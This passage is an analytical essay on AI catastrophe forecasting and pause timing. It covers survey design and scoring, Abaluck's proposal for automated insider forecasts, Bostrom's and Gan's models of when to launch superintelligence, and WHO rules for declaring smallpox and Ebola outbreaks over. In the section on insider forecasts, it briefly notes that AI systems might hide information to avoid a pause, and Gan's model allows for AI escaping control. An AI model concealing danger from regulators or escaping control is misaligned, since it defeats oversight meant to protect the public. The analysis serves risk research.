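*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) points out that a group's forecast can also change solely because its membership has changed. LEAP can partly avoid this problem by comparing answers from the same people. In spring 2026 it repeated a question from nine months earlier about how much AI will affect society by 2040, on a ten-level scale. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, so these increases came from people changing their minds.

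### A design that separates the causes

In a better survey, forecasters would estimate the risk over a period of fixed length, such as the next ten years, so that their estimates don't fall just because less time remains. They would also estimate the risk for a later period in advance, and the survey would keep returning members' answers separate from those of new members. The following answers are invented.

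| Asked in | Panel | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Original members | Catastrophe in 2027–36? | 2.0% |
| End of 2026 | Original members | Catastrophe in 2031–40, if none before? | 1.5% |
| End of 2030 | Original members | Catastrophe in 2031–40? | 1.2% |
| End of 2030 | All members, including new ones | Catastrophe in 2031–40? | 0.9% |

The published ten-year forecast falls by 1.1 percentage points, from 2.0 to 0.9 percent. In 2026, the original members had already predicted 0.5 points of this drop. Another 0.3 points come from what they learned in the next four years, and the last 0.3 come from the new members.

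The 0.3-point fall that came from what the original members learned could mean that the world became safer than they expected, or that it had always been safer than they thought. The survey's organisers could help distinguish these explanations by asking members in 2030 how dangerous 2027–30 had been. If members give a lower figure than they gave in advance, they have probably revised their view of the danger itself. Hindsight makes such answers less reliable, especially after four quiet years.

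Conditional questions can link a change in a forecast to a policy or milestone. Suppose that in 2026 the original members put the risk for 2031–40 at 1.0 percent if a certain treaty is in force by 2030 and 1.6 percent if it isn't. The treaty then takes effect, and in 2030 they put the risk at 1.2 percent. Their forecast has fallen since 2026, but it is higher than the 1.0 percent they had predicted with the treaty in force, so other developments must have raised their estimate.

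The treaty may not be the cause of the gap between 1.0 and 1.6 percent, because countries that manage to sign one may already be on better terms, which would lower the risk anyway. LEAP's scenarios have the same limitation, since a world with rapid AI progress may differ in other ways from one with slow progress.

Forecasts conditional on the pace of AI progress can reveal a change that the overall forecast hides. Suppose progress could only be slow or rapid, and forecasters put the chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if it is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. If they raised the probability of rapid progress from 20 to 50 percent, their overall forecast would rise from 3.6 to 6 percent, although neither scenario had become more dangerous. Better safety methods could lower both conditional forecasts while the overall forecast kept rising because rapid progress had become more likely.

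The conditions need precise wording. LEAP asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

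Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If AI has not caused extinction by 2100, the experts' forecast of 3 percent will score 0.0009 and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent will score about 0.00001. The lower forecast will score slightly better whether or not it was better founded. If extinction does happen, nobody will be left to award a prize, so a forecaster who cared only about winning should answer zero.

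The tournament's organisers dealt with this by using reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030. Participants had to predict what other experts and superforecasters would forecast, and the most accurate scored best. The organisers could calculate these scores without waiting for 2100.

People who scored well on reciprocal scoring, which rewards predicting other people's forecasts, tended to give lower risks. Among AI experts, the median forecast for the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent overall but 0.24 percent in the top fifth for reciprocal scoring, which was only five people. Hadshar sees some reason to give such forecasters more weight, but notes that superforecasters did better mainly because they were good at predicting one another. They are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts. Reciprocal scoring also cannot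 correct an error that everyone shares, because it rewards people for predicting the error.

Questions about other people's opinions are also easy to misread. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a reader objected to how the institute had presented such a question, and the institute corrected its account of one result.

Conditional trees connect a distant risk to earlier events that people can check. Researchers ask experts which developments in the next few years would most change their view of the risk, then ask forecasters to estimate it with and without each development. For example, a forecaster might put the chance of extinction at 2 percent overall, 6 percent if a warning sign appears by 2030, and 1 percent if it does not. The forecaster must then give the warning sign a 20 percent chance of appearing, because 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. A question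 is most useful if the two conditional estimates are far apart and neither outcome is very unlikely. But the result in 2030 can test only the 20 percent estimate, so people must still judge whether 6 percent was the right response to the warning sign.

Forecasts of smaller disasters might provide some of these checks. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent. Both groups gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031.

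### Automated forecasts from inside the laboratories

Outside forecasters also lack information that AI companies keep secret. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes giving it to forecasting models. A government agency or its contractor would run several of these models, with read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading laboratory. Each model would separately forecast dangerous events over the next one, three, six and twelve months, assuming each laboratory carried on as planned.

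If the forecast risk crossed a threshold, regulators would step in, most naturally by pausing development. The pause would end once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen and stayed down for a set period. This is close to the design above, because the length of that period and the condition both stay fixed.

Abaluck gives an example of how specific each question must be: will an AI-assisted biological incident kill at least a million people anywhere in the world by 1 June 2029 if OpenAI releases a hypothetical GPT-7 without certain safeguards a year before that date? The incident counts only if access to the model contributed substantially to it.

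Because such events are rare, the models would also forecast more frequent outcomes, such as release dates, the benchmark scores of unreleased models and minor security failures. Before relying on the models, regulators could use these forecasts to test whether inside information gives the models an advantage over human forecasters.

When Abaluck wrote the proposal in June 2026, the best models were about as accurate as the median member of the public and still behind superforecasters. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. But the institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions.

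Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result. In its work for clients, the company has not found that AI matches superforecasters, though it says its sample is small and it has a commercial interest in superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting website, clearly beat a team of the best bots in the second quarter of 2025 and still led individual bots in its later rankings.

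Neither side's evidence concerns very small probabilities, so success at forecasting release dates does not show that a model can estimate such small chances accurately. When a model gives 3,000 independent events a 0.1 percent chance each, about three should happen if it is right, and about nine if the true chance is 0.3 percent. It would therefore take thousands of such forecasts to tell whether the model's estimate is too low.

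Laboratories, or the AI systems they are building, might also hide information to avoid a pause. Abaluck suggests auditing laboratories, imposing heavy penalties and using forecasting models of different origins without telling the laboratories which ones, but accepts that preventing all concealment by AI is probably impossible. A forecast could therefore fall because the laboratory had become better at hiding the danger.

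The proposal doesn't specify which threshold should trigger a pause, though it treats a 10 percent risk of extinction within a year as a clear case for immediate action. It also suggests that the headline figure might be the largest of the separate risks, which could hide a large total made up of many small ones.

### Forecasts end before the model does

A forecast for 2100 also doesn't cover later centuries. In a 2026 preprint, Sepulveda-Jimenez estimates the chance that civilisation suffers an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years under three models of the hazard. These are the time of perils; a Markov chain, in which civilisation moves at random between stages and any of several dangers could end it; and a causal model, in which the hazard depends on how technological capability and governance develop.

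The analysis starts with a probability distribution for the unknown rates. It sets the background risk using Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' bound on natural extinction, then updates the distribution using the tournament's forecasts of extinction by 2100. The median chance of collapse ranges from about 0.01 to 0.49, depending on the structure chosen. This choice affects the result more than the remaining uncertainty within any one structure does.

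This is a single author's preprint, and the two extreme figures depend on its starting assumptions. They also come from different conditions. The lowest is labelled "post-alignment" and seems to describe a world that has already dealt with AI, so the range is wider than it would be if only the structures differed. The analysis also has to link extinction, which the forecasters considered, to collapse, which the models describe. Sepulveda-Jimenez finds that the data provide almost no information about that link.

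A much simpler calculation also supports the main conclusion, so the conclusion does not depend on the details of the preprint. Each row below is an illustration matching the superforecasters' 1 percent chance of extinction by 2100 and their annual risk of 0.014 percent just before then.

| Hazard rate after 2100 | Chance of extinction within 1,000 years of 2023 |
|---|---|
| Drops to zero | 1% |
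| Halves every century | 3% |
| Stays constant | 13% |
| Doubles every three centuries | 37% |

Even perfectly accurate forecasts up to 2100 would fit all four rows equally well. Choosing between the rows would require forecasts about later centuries, and nobody has a track record of forecasting accurately that far ahead.

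## How long is it worth waiting for the risk to fall?

Nobody can forecast the hazard rate centuries ahead, but governments and companies may soon have to decide when to take a dangerous step that could end the risk period. The main example is launching a superintelligence, which could protect humanity from other dangers or kill everyone. Waiting gives safety researchers time to make the launch safer but leaves humanity exposed to the other dangers for longer.

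### The simplest stopping rule

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, credits Damon Binder with a minimalist model from 2021 that contains only these two risks. Write m for the background hazard rate, which covers everything except the launch. Write P for the chance that the launch ends in extinction. It starts at P₀ and falls at a rate k as safety research advances:

P = P₀e^(−kt).

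A successful launch ends all danger for good. If people launch at time t, humanity's chance of long-run survival is the chance of surviving the wait multiplied by the chance of surviving the launch:

W = e^(−mt) × (1 − P).

Waiting for a short extra time dt shrinks the first factor by the fraction m × dt. It also lowers P by kP × dt, which raises the second factor by the fraction kP/(1 − P) × dt. At the best moment to launch, the loss and the gain are equal, so m = kP/(1 − P). Solving for P gives the stopping point

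P* = m/(m + k).

People should wait to launch until the risk falls to P*. The wait is ln(P₀/P*)/k years, or zero if the risk is already below P*.

Suppose the background hazard is 1 percent a year, k is 20 percent a year and a launch today would carry a 30 percent risk. The stopping point is 0.01/0.21, or about 4.8 percent, and the risk takes about 9.2 years to fall that far.

| Wait | Launch risk | Chance of surviving the wait | Chance of surviving both |
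|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 70% |
| 5 years | 11% | 95% | 85% |
| 9.2 years | 4.8% | 91% | 87% |
| 20 years | 0.5% | 82% | 81% |
| 50 years | 0.001% | 61% | 61% |

The risk level at which people should launch does not depend on P₀, the risk of launching today. If P₀ were 60 percent instead of 30, people should still launch when the risk falls to 4.8 percent, but they would have to wait another 3.5 years.

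The background hazard matters much more. If it is 0.1 percent a year, the best wait is about 20 years, and the launch risk is then 0.5 percent. If it is 5 percent a year, the best wait is only two years, and the launch risk is then 20 percent. A government that put its own risk of destruction at 5 percent a year, and cared only about its own survival, would launch far too early for everyone else.

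### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom's model takes a person-affecting perspective, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously. Bostrom therefore compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

In the simplest case, the choice is between launching now and never launching. People have 40 years left to live on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would lower everyone's mortality to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

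(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below about 97 percent.

The cut-off depends on how much life a success would add. If a success added only 20 years to an expected 40, the cut-off would be 33 percent. The comparison also leaves out the option of launching later. Someone who could halve a 97 percent risk by waiting a few years would have good reason to wait.

To find the best time, Bostrom treats mortality as a constant hazard of m₀ = 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year, before a successful launch and m₁ = 1/1,400, or 0.07 percent, after it. In the notation above, people alive today can expect the most years of life if the launch happens when the risk reaches

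P* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k).

This is almost the same as Binder's rule. The important difference is that the background hazard is now the rate at which individual people die, mostly from disease and old age, rather than the rate at which humanity might end.

The table applies Bostrom's formula to a launch that would carry a 50 percent risk today.

| Fall in launch risk per year of waiting | Best wait | Risk at launch |
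|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 3% | 4.4 years | 44% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch, while progress in between leads to the longest waits. Very fast progress soon makes the risk so small that waiting longer gains little. If progress is very slow, people die during the wait and the launch becomes hardly any safer. In the first row, a year's delay would improve the chance of surviving the launch by only half a percentage point, while about 2.5 percent of the people alive today would die before it happened.

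Bostrom then adds refinements. People who care less about the distant future place less value on the long life after a success, so they should wait longer. Discounting the future at 3 percent a year lengthens the wait in the third row from 9.4 to 11.3 years. But if life after a success would also be much better than life now, discounting can shorten the wait, because impatient people want the better life sooner. Aversion to risk lengthens the wait. None of these changes produces very long delays unless the initial risk is very high.

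### The case for a short pause late on

Safety research may progress unevenly. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems and theories about stronger ones. Once it exists but before anyone deploys it widely, they can run it in confinement, look for ways it fails and use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year, and then much slower progress as researchers run out of easy problems.

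The stopping rule shows why this favours a short pause. Suppose a launch would carry a 20 percent risk when AGI first exists. Research halves the risk in the first three months, halves it again over the next year, and then reduces it by 5 percent a year. The stopping point is 0.9 percent during the first three months and 3.4 percent during the following year. The launch risk stays above the stopping point in both periods, so people should keep waiting. After 15 months, progress slows and the stopping point rises to 32 percent. The launch risk is 5 percent by then, so they should launch.

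Bostrom summarises the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some of his scenarios, it is best to speed up the work before AGI to reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner.

Safety tests can improve on a fixed launch date, because people could launch early if a system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. But a test may provide little evidence of how small a risk is. In one version of the model, a system with a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe passes a test 80 percent of the time, and a system with a 10 percent chance passes 90 percent of the time. A pass is therefore only 1.125 times as likely from the safer system.

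The model also leaves out how anyone would carry out a pause. Bostrom says a pause could come too early and make people unwilling to pause again, push development into secret or military programmes, or become a permanent ban. The safest kind may be one in which the leading developer uses up its technological lead, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. But the lead may be only a few months. Bostrom therefore says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

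### Consent and preferences

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom does not think this disclaimer is enough. He counts Bostrom among the people who have most influenced his views on AI, but objects to him publishing the case for existing people now and leaving future generations for later work. That later work may come too late if policymakers act on the first analysis.

Haggstrom also doubts that the model describes what people want. He thinks an ordinary person would not accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. People may also care about generations not yet born. Bostrom considers people's concern for their relatives and friends, but only for those already alive.

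Haggstrom cites no survey, so his claim about ordinary people is a guess. If he is right, adjusting the model's parameters will not reconcile it with their views. Bostrom allows for people who would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. With his middle setting for this aversion to risk, and no discounting, the cut-off in the choice between now and never falls only from 97 to 93 percent. It would fall to 1 percent only if one assumed that people place almost no value on extra years of life.

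The objection about consent does not depend on these numbers. Haggstrom thinks requiring agreement from everyone on Earth would amount to a ban, but that nobody should launch a superintelligence without the support of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom does not discuss consent. The surgery comparison supports Haggstrom on this point, because a surgeon needs a patient's permission even when the operation would lengthen the patient's life.

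### What changes if future generations count

If future generations count as much as people alive today, the main drawback of waiting is the chance that some other catastrophe ends humanity before the launch. Hundreds of millions of people could die of old age during a ten-year wait, which would be a terrible loss, but humanity would still have its future. Binder's rule applies again, with m now standing for the existential hazard from everything except the launch, rather than an individual's risk of death.

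This illustration again starts with a launch risk of 50 percent, and sets the background existential hazard at 0.1 percent a year.

| Fall in launch risk per year of waiting | Best wait for existing people | Best wait for humanity's survival | Risk at launch in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 170 years | 9.0% |
| 3% | 4.4 years | 90 years | 3.2% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 38 years | 0.9% |
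| 50% | 3.9 years | 8.4 years | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 3.1 years | 0.04% |

The two perspectives nearly agree if safety research works very quickly, but disagree completely if it works slowly. If the risk falls by 1 percent a year, launching immediately is best for existing people, while waiting 170 years is best for humanity. Bostrom acknowledges this in a footnote, citing his 2003 argument that even very long delays could be worthwhile from an impersonal point of view if they lower existential risk.

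A wait of 170 years also assumes that safety research continues throughout and that people can hold back the launch for that long. A competitor might launch first, or the ban might outlast the reason for it. Very slow progress therefore supports a very long delay only if the research continues and these problems are avoided.

### Promising a ceiling and a deadline

In Binder's and Bostrom's models, a single decision-maker knows how fast safety research lowers the risk. Gan asks what a regulator who doesn't know this can promise.

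The model covers the period between two milestones. It begins with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. A laboratory's hazard rate at any moment is

(state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S),

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. The state hazard comes from operating the current AI model for another month, and the step hazard from advancing to a stronger one. Adding 0.69 to S halves both.

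The regulator promises to keep the hazard rate at or below a stated level, called the risk ceiling. It also promises that each stage of development will arrive by a deadline, so that a rival country does not overtake the leading one.

Gan takes the main inputs for a numerical scenario from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and proposes policies for it. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The deadline allows 12 months of delay, because a rival would need about a year to catch up. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent a month for each.

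A few steps show whether the regulator can keep both promises:

- Without any safety knowledge, the final AI model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling.
- Getting it under the ceiling takes about 5.8 halvings, since 2^5.8 is roughly 57.
- If the laboratory spends all its computing power on safety research, and the research is as productive as the scenario assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months. All of them take at least 17.2 months.
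- The laboratory has at most 30 months, made up of the original 18 and the 12 months of permitted delay.

The promises look achievable at this "fitted" productivity, but if research were half as productive, the halvings would take more than 34 months. No rule can keep both promises if productivity is below 17.2/30, or about 0.57, of the fitted value. Even above that limit, success is not certain, because the calculation leaves no computing power for developing the AI.

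### Learning first and catching up later

Gan proposes a policy called learn-then-replay. For the first 12 months, the laboratory stops improving its AI and spends all its computing power on safety research. It then follows its original development schedule one year late.

The second phase needs only a small share of the laboratory's computing power. The supply doubles every six months, so after a year it is four times as large. The laboratory can then repeat its original research with one eighth of its supply instead of half, and use the other seven eighths for safety.

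Both promises hold under this policy if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. At exactly 0.69, the chance of catastrophe during the period is 8 percent. At the fitted productivity, the chance is 2 percent under learn-then-replay, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan cannot say whether some other policy would work.

In exchange for this safety, customers would get no AI services from the laboratory for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of its services over five years. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the fitted value, a shorter version would need only 7.5 months of learning. Customers would then lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value, and a risk of 8 percent would remain.

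A ceiling on the monthly hazard does not by itself keep the total risk low. A hazard at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month for all 30 months would give a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. Learn-then-replay has a much lower total risk because its hazard reaches the ceiling only at the very end. A laboratory that just slowed down enough to stay under the ceiling could spend so many extra months in danger that its total risk rose.

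Gan's preferred timing seems to contradict Bostrom's. If research is equally productive throughout and all its lessons carry over to stronger AI, a 12-month pause works best at the beginning, when it can cut the risk from 75 to 15 percent. This is because what researchers learn early makes every later model safer, and the early models are not very dangerous to keep running. By the last two months of the 18-month period, an extra month of ordinary safety research would add more risk than it removed.

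Bostrom's assumptions change the best date to begin a pause. If research on the final model is three times as productive as research on the first, and half of what researchers learn early is useless by the end, the best pause begins in month 9 and cuts the risk by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for an immediate pause. Either assumption alone has little effect.

The models also differ in how dangerous a pause is. In Bostrom's, the finished AGI stays confined, so the main risk of waiting is that people die of ordinary causes. In Gan's, the laboratory keeps running its latest AI system, which may escape control during the pause. A late pause is therefore much more attractive if developers can contain the system they are studying.

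### The number nobody has measured

All three models depend on how much a year or month of safety research lowers the risk. Nobody has measured this, because nobody knows the hazard rate before or after the research.

The AI Futures Project judges that the risk is 75 percent at full speed and would fall to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan infers the productivity from these two judgements, assuming that such a system would have the same effect as a 12-month pause at the start.

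These probabilities correspond to cumulative hazards of 1.386 and 0.511. The pause adds about 0.018, so a year of research has to reduce the original hazard from 1.386 to 0.493. This means research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard per month, with the usual 5 percent of computing power devoted to safety. That figure comes entirely from opinions about the risk with and without a policy, not from a measurement of research productivity.

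A different opinion could reverse the conclusion. If the AI Futures Project had judged that the same system would lower the risk only to 60 percent, a rough calculation with Gan's formulas would give a rate of 3.6 percent a month instead of 8.3. At that rate, even 30 months of safety research alone would not bring the final model under the same ceiling.

Gan repeats the calculation with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent instead of 75 percent, keeping the pause's proportional reduction in hazard the same and lowering the ceiling to match. The limits remain 0.57 and 0.69 because they depend on how much research reduces the danger relative to its starting level.

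They also depend on whether early lessons remain useful. If half the knowledge is lost by the end of the period, learn-then-replay works only if productivity is at least 1.07 times the fitted value, so it fails even if the fitted value is right.

Binder's rule gives some idea of how much a wrong forecast of research progress would lower the chance of survival. In the example with a 30 percent launch risk and a 1 percent background hazard, suppose people wait 9.2 years because they expect the launch risk to fall by 20 percent a year, but it falls by only 2 percent. Their chance of survival is 68 percent, compared with 70 percent if they had launched at once. If they launch at once when research would have lowered the risk by 20 percent a year, their chance is 70 percent instead of 87. Too much pessimism about research therefore does far more harm in this example than too much optimism. With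 a high background hazard, an unnecessary wait would do much more harm.

### If danger continues after the launch

Each model has to assume something about the world after a success, and all three are hopeful.

| Model | What it tries to achieve | Danger after a success |
|---|---|---|
| Binder | The best chance that humanity survives | None |
| Bostrom | The most years of life for existing people | Each person has a 0.07 percent chance of dying per year |
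| Gan, main scenario | A ceiling on risk and a limit on delay | None counted |

Gan stops the count because an AI that outperforms top experts and is still under control might help align its successors. But it might not, and other dangers could remain after a successful launch.

In Binder's rule, m should include only the part of the background hazard that a launch would remove. Humanity faces the rest whether it launches early or late, so the rest lowers its overall chance of survival without affecting the best date. If the launch removes half of a 1 percent hazard, the stopping point falls from 4.8 to 2.4 percent, and the best wait grows from 9.2 to about 12.5 years. If the launch removes none of the hazard, there is no reason to accept any launch risk for the sake of survival. People who doubt that superintelligence would end the risk period should therefore be willing to wait longer for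 it.

Danger from the AI itself may also continue after the last milestone, and Gan considers versions in which it does so but declines as safety research continues. The table shows how many percentage points each rule takes off the chance of catastrophe when adjusted to cause a year's delay. The total risk at full speed is always 75 percent, and only its timing changes.

| Rule | All danger before the end | A quarter of it afterwards | The final model's full state hazard continues |
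|---|---|---|---|
| Pause with more safety research | 55 | 54 | 56 |
| Pause with no safety effort | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| Only older AI models may help with research | 7 | 12 | 30 |
| Risk ceiling | 11 | 20 | 52 |

The last two rules slow development mostly near the end. This late delay is far more valuable if the danger continues past that point, because the extra knowledge then reduces the risk for as long as the danger lasts. If the danger stops there, little risk is left for it to reduce.

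The learn-then-replay policy shows how much a continuing danger could add. At the lowest productivity for which the policy works, the hazard rate equals the ceiling when development ends. Half of that hazard comes from taking new steps, so it disappears then. The other half, about 0.0246 a month, comes from the existence of the final model and could continue.

Suppose this remaining hazard continues and ordinary safety research reduces it by about 6 percent a month. It then adds up to about 0.41 over all later time, on top of 0.08 from the whole development period, which raises the total chance of catastrophe from 8 percent to 39 percent. If research productivity matched Gan's fitted value, the total chance would be only about 5 percent. At the lower productivity, a regulator who kept both promises and declared the danger over on the day development ended would have counted only a sixth of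 the total hazard.

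## How do public bodies declare the end of a danger that fades?

Public health officials often have to decide when a danger is over, and later events can show whether they were right. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, has overseen three kinds of ending.

| | Smallpox | Ebola | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What ended | Spread between people, worldwide | One outbreak | The international emergency |
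| Rule | At least two years of active searching since the last known case | 42 days since the last patient tested negative for the second time | The disease no longer meets the legal criteria for an emergency |
| Main evidence | Searches, laboratory tests and visits by independent experts | No new cases under active surveillance | Falling deaths and hospital admissions, and high immunity |
| Who decided | WHO's member states, advised by an independent commission | The national government or WHO | WHO's Director-General, advised by a committee |
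| What remained | Virus in laboratories | A chance of new outbreaks | A virus circulating everywhere |

### Two years without smallpox

The last case of endemic smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977. *The Certification of Eradication*, a chapter in WHO's official history of the campaign, explains how officials satisfied themselves that it was the last. A mistake would have been dangerous, because countries planned to stop routine vaccination once they accepted that the disease was gone.

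Smallpox cases were unusually easy to count. The disease had no animal reservoir, and people infected without symptoms were rare and did not pass it on, so if nobody was visibly ill, the virus was not spreading. Yellow fever had also seemed a candidate for eradication until scientists realised in the mid-1930s that animals carry the virus too.

In 1967 a WHO expert group set the waiting period for smallpox at two years. The chapter calls this choice "arbitrary" and says it was made without much discussion, but experience later supported it. In Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, health workers discovered outbreaks 10 to 34 weeks after transmission had apparently stopped, so the two-year wait was about three times the longest delay. WHO's smallpox staff came to believe that one year would be enough in countries with active surveillance, but they kept the longer period to be safe.

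The wait counted as evidence only because people were looking for cases. Laboratories tested 288 specimens in 1974 and more than 4,200 a year in 1978 and 1979, and found no smallpox in any specimen after October 1977. In 1978, WHO offered $1,000 to the first person to report a confirmed case that had spread from person to person, but nobody collected the reward.

Rewards also helped counter an incentive to hide cases. In parts of India, a reported case counted as evidence that the local health officer had vaccinated badly, so some officers hid cases. Junior staff who wanted the reward bypassed these officers and reported to more senior officials. Search teams also asked villagers whether they had heard of the reward, which showed how well earlier searches had covered the area.

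WHO's own staff had a stake in success, so WHO sent independent commissions to most of the countries where smallpox had recently been endemic. Seventy-six experts from 48 countries served on them, some from the countries most likely to import the disease if a commission was wrong. Members chose which villages and clinics to visit and concentrated on areas with poor records or unusual risks. In May 1980, all 155 member states accepted that smallpox was gone.

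The conclusion covered spread between people but not virus kept in laboratories, because nobody could verify that every freezer in the world was clear of it. In August 1978, ten months after the case in Somalia, smallpox broke out in Birmingham, England, where a university laboratory was working with the virus. The commission treated this like an imported case and did not restart the two-year count. That was reasonable, since a laboratory accident is not a sign of hidden spread, but the main remaining danger now came from laboratories, which the two-year rule did not cover.

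WHO separately reduced the danger from laboratory stocks of smallpox virus. It had identified at least 76 laboratories with the virus, but by July 1978 the known number had fallen to 14. WHO's *Post-eradication* (2016) describes a five-year programme that followed the declaration of eradication. Vaccination stopped except for researchers at special risk, while surveillance for monkeypox, a related disease, continued in West and Central Africa.

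### Forty-two days without Ebola

The Ebola rule is based on the incubation period, the time between infection and symptoms, which lasts at most 21 days. WHO's *Are the Ebola outbreaks in Nigeria and Senegal over?* (2014) explains that a country must go twice that long, 42 days, without a new case before its outbreak can be declared over. During that time it must also have good diagnostic capacity and active surveillance to find hidden chains of infection. National governments can make the declaration themselves, as the health minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo did in June 2020 for an outbreak that had lasted almost two years (WHO, 2020).

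Ebola has come back after several such declarations. WHO declared Liberia free of it in May 2015 and again in September, and WHQR, an American public radio station, reports that a new case appeared after each declaration. WHO then announced in *Latest Ebola outbreak over in Liberia; West Africa is at zero* (14 January 2016) that all known chains of transmission in West Africa had stopped, but warned that more flare-ups were likely.

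Within five months, all three of the worst-hit countries had had another Ebola outbreak. WHO (2016) marked the end of Sierra Leone's on 17 March. Guinea's ended on 1 June, according to Medical Xpress' *Latest Ebola outbreak in Guinea is over* (2016), and Liberia's on 9 June, according to WHO's *End of the most recent Ebola virus disease outbreak in Liberia* (2016). The Congolese province of North Kivu, which the 2020 declaration had covered, had a resurgence in early 2021. The last patient left hospital 37 days after health workers identified the resurgence, according to African News Agency's *42-day countdown to clear DRC, Guinea of Ebola begins*.

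Ebola virus can persist in some survivors for months after they recover, much longer than the incubation period, so a new chain of infection can start long after the 42 days are over. WHO therefore continues surveillance after it declares that transmission has ended. Guinea, for example, entered 90 days of heightened surveillance after WHO's declaration (*End of Ebola transmission in Guinea*, 2015).

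In *A Quantitative Framework for Defining the End of an Infectious Disease Outbreak*, Djaafara, Imai and colleagues (2020) tested the 42-day rule on simulated outbreaks and concluded that the period is too short and too sensitive to unreported cases. They suggest a preliminary declaration 63 days after the last known patient fell ill, followed by 90 days of enhanced surveillance.

The waiting periods under the two rules start at different times. If the last patient dies a week after falling ill, the 42-day wait ends on day 49 of the illness, two weeks earlier than the wait under the proposed rule. If the patient instead recovers and tests negative for the second time on day 25, the 42-day wait ends on day 67. The existing rule therefore allows the earliest declaration when the last patient dies quickly, although a quick death does not make hidden cases elsewhere any less likely.

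### The probability that an outbreak is over

Epidemiologists can also calculate an end-of-outbreak probability, the chance that no further cases will occur. In a simple version, each patient infects R other people on average, and the number varies at random around that average (a Poisson distribution). Write q for the share of those infections that would show up more than t days after the patient fell ill. The expected number of cases still to come from the last patient is then Rq, and the chance that there are none is

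e^(−Rq).

This has the same form as the chance of surviving a cumulative hazard. If several patients fell ill recently, one adds their values of Rq. The delays in this example are invented.

| Days since the last patient fell ill | Infections that would still be to come | Chance it is over, R = 0.5 | Chance it is over, R = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 90% | 67% |
| 30 | 5% | 98% | 90% |
| 40 | 1% | 99.5% | 98% |

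Thirty days without a new case are much stronger evidence that an outbreak is over if it was already under control than if it was not. *Optimizing the timing of an end-of-outbreak declaration*, a study of Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, points out that a fixed waiting period does not account for this difference.

*Exact calculation of end-of-outbreak probabilities using contact tracing data* applies a more detailed model to a small Ebola outbreak in Likati, in the same country. The last recorded case was on 11 May 2017, and the official declaration came 52 days later, on 2 July. The paper calculates when the probability that the outbreak was over would have passed each of a range of thresholds. A lower threshold allows an earlier declaration but carries a higher risk of further cases. At every threshold considered, using data on who had infected whom would have allowed an earlier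 declaration than an older method without those data.

These calculations can go badly wrong if cases go unreported. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a hidden chain of infection remains, and that it would have produced three more cases by now. If health workers have an 80 percent chance of detecting each case, they would miss all three only 0.8 percent of the time, so if no cases are reported, the chance that the chain exists falls to 0.2 percent. If they have only a 50 percent chance of detecting each case, it falls to 3 percent.

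In *Estimation of end-of-outbreak probabilities*, Plank, Hart and colleagues (2025) developed a method for estimating the probability that an outbreak is over, allowing for incomplete and delayed reports. They add that officials who know this probability must still weigh the benefits of a declaration, such as lifting restrictions, against the risk that cases return.

### When to stop looking for a weed

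Managers can't be sure that they have eradicated an invasive plant, because surveys can miss plants and seeds can survive in the soil for years. In *Optimal eradication*, Regan, McCarthy and colleagues (2006) observe that managers often declare success once they are 95 or 99 percent confident. They call these thresholds arbitrary and propose that managers instead stop searching when the expected cost outweighs the expected benefit.

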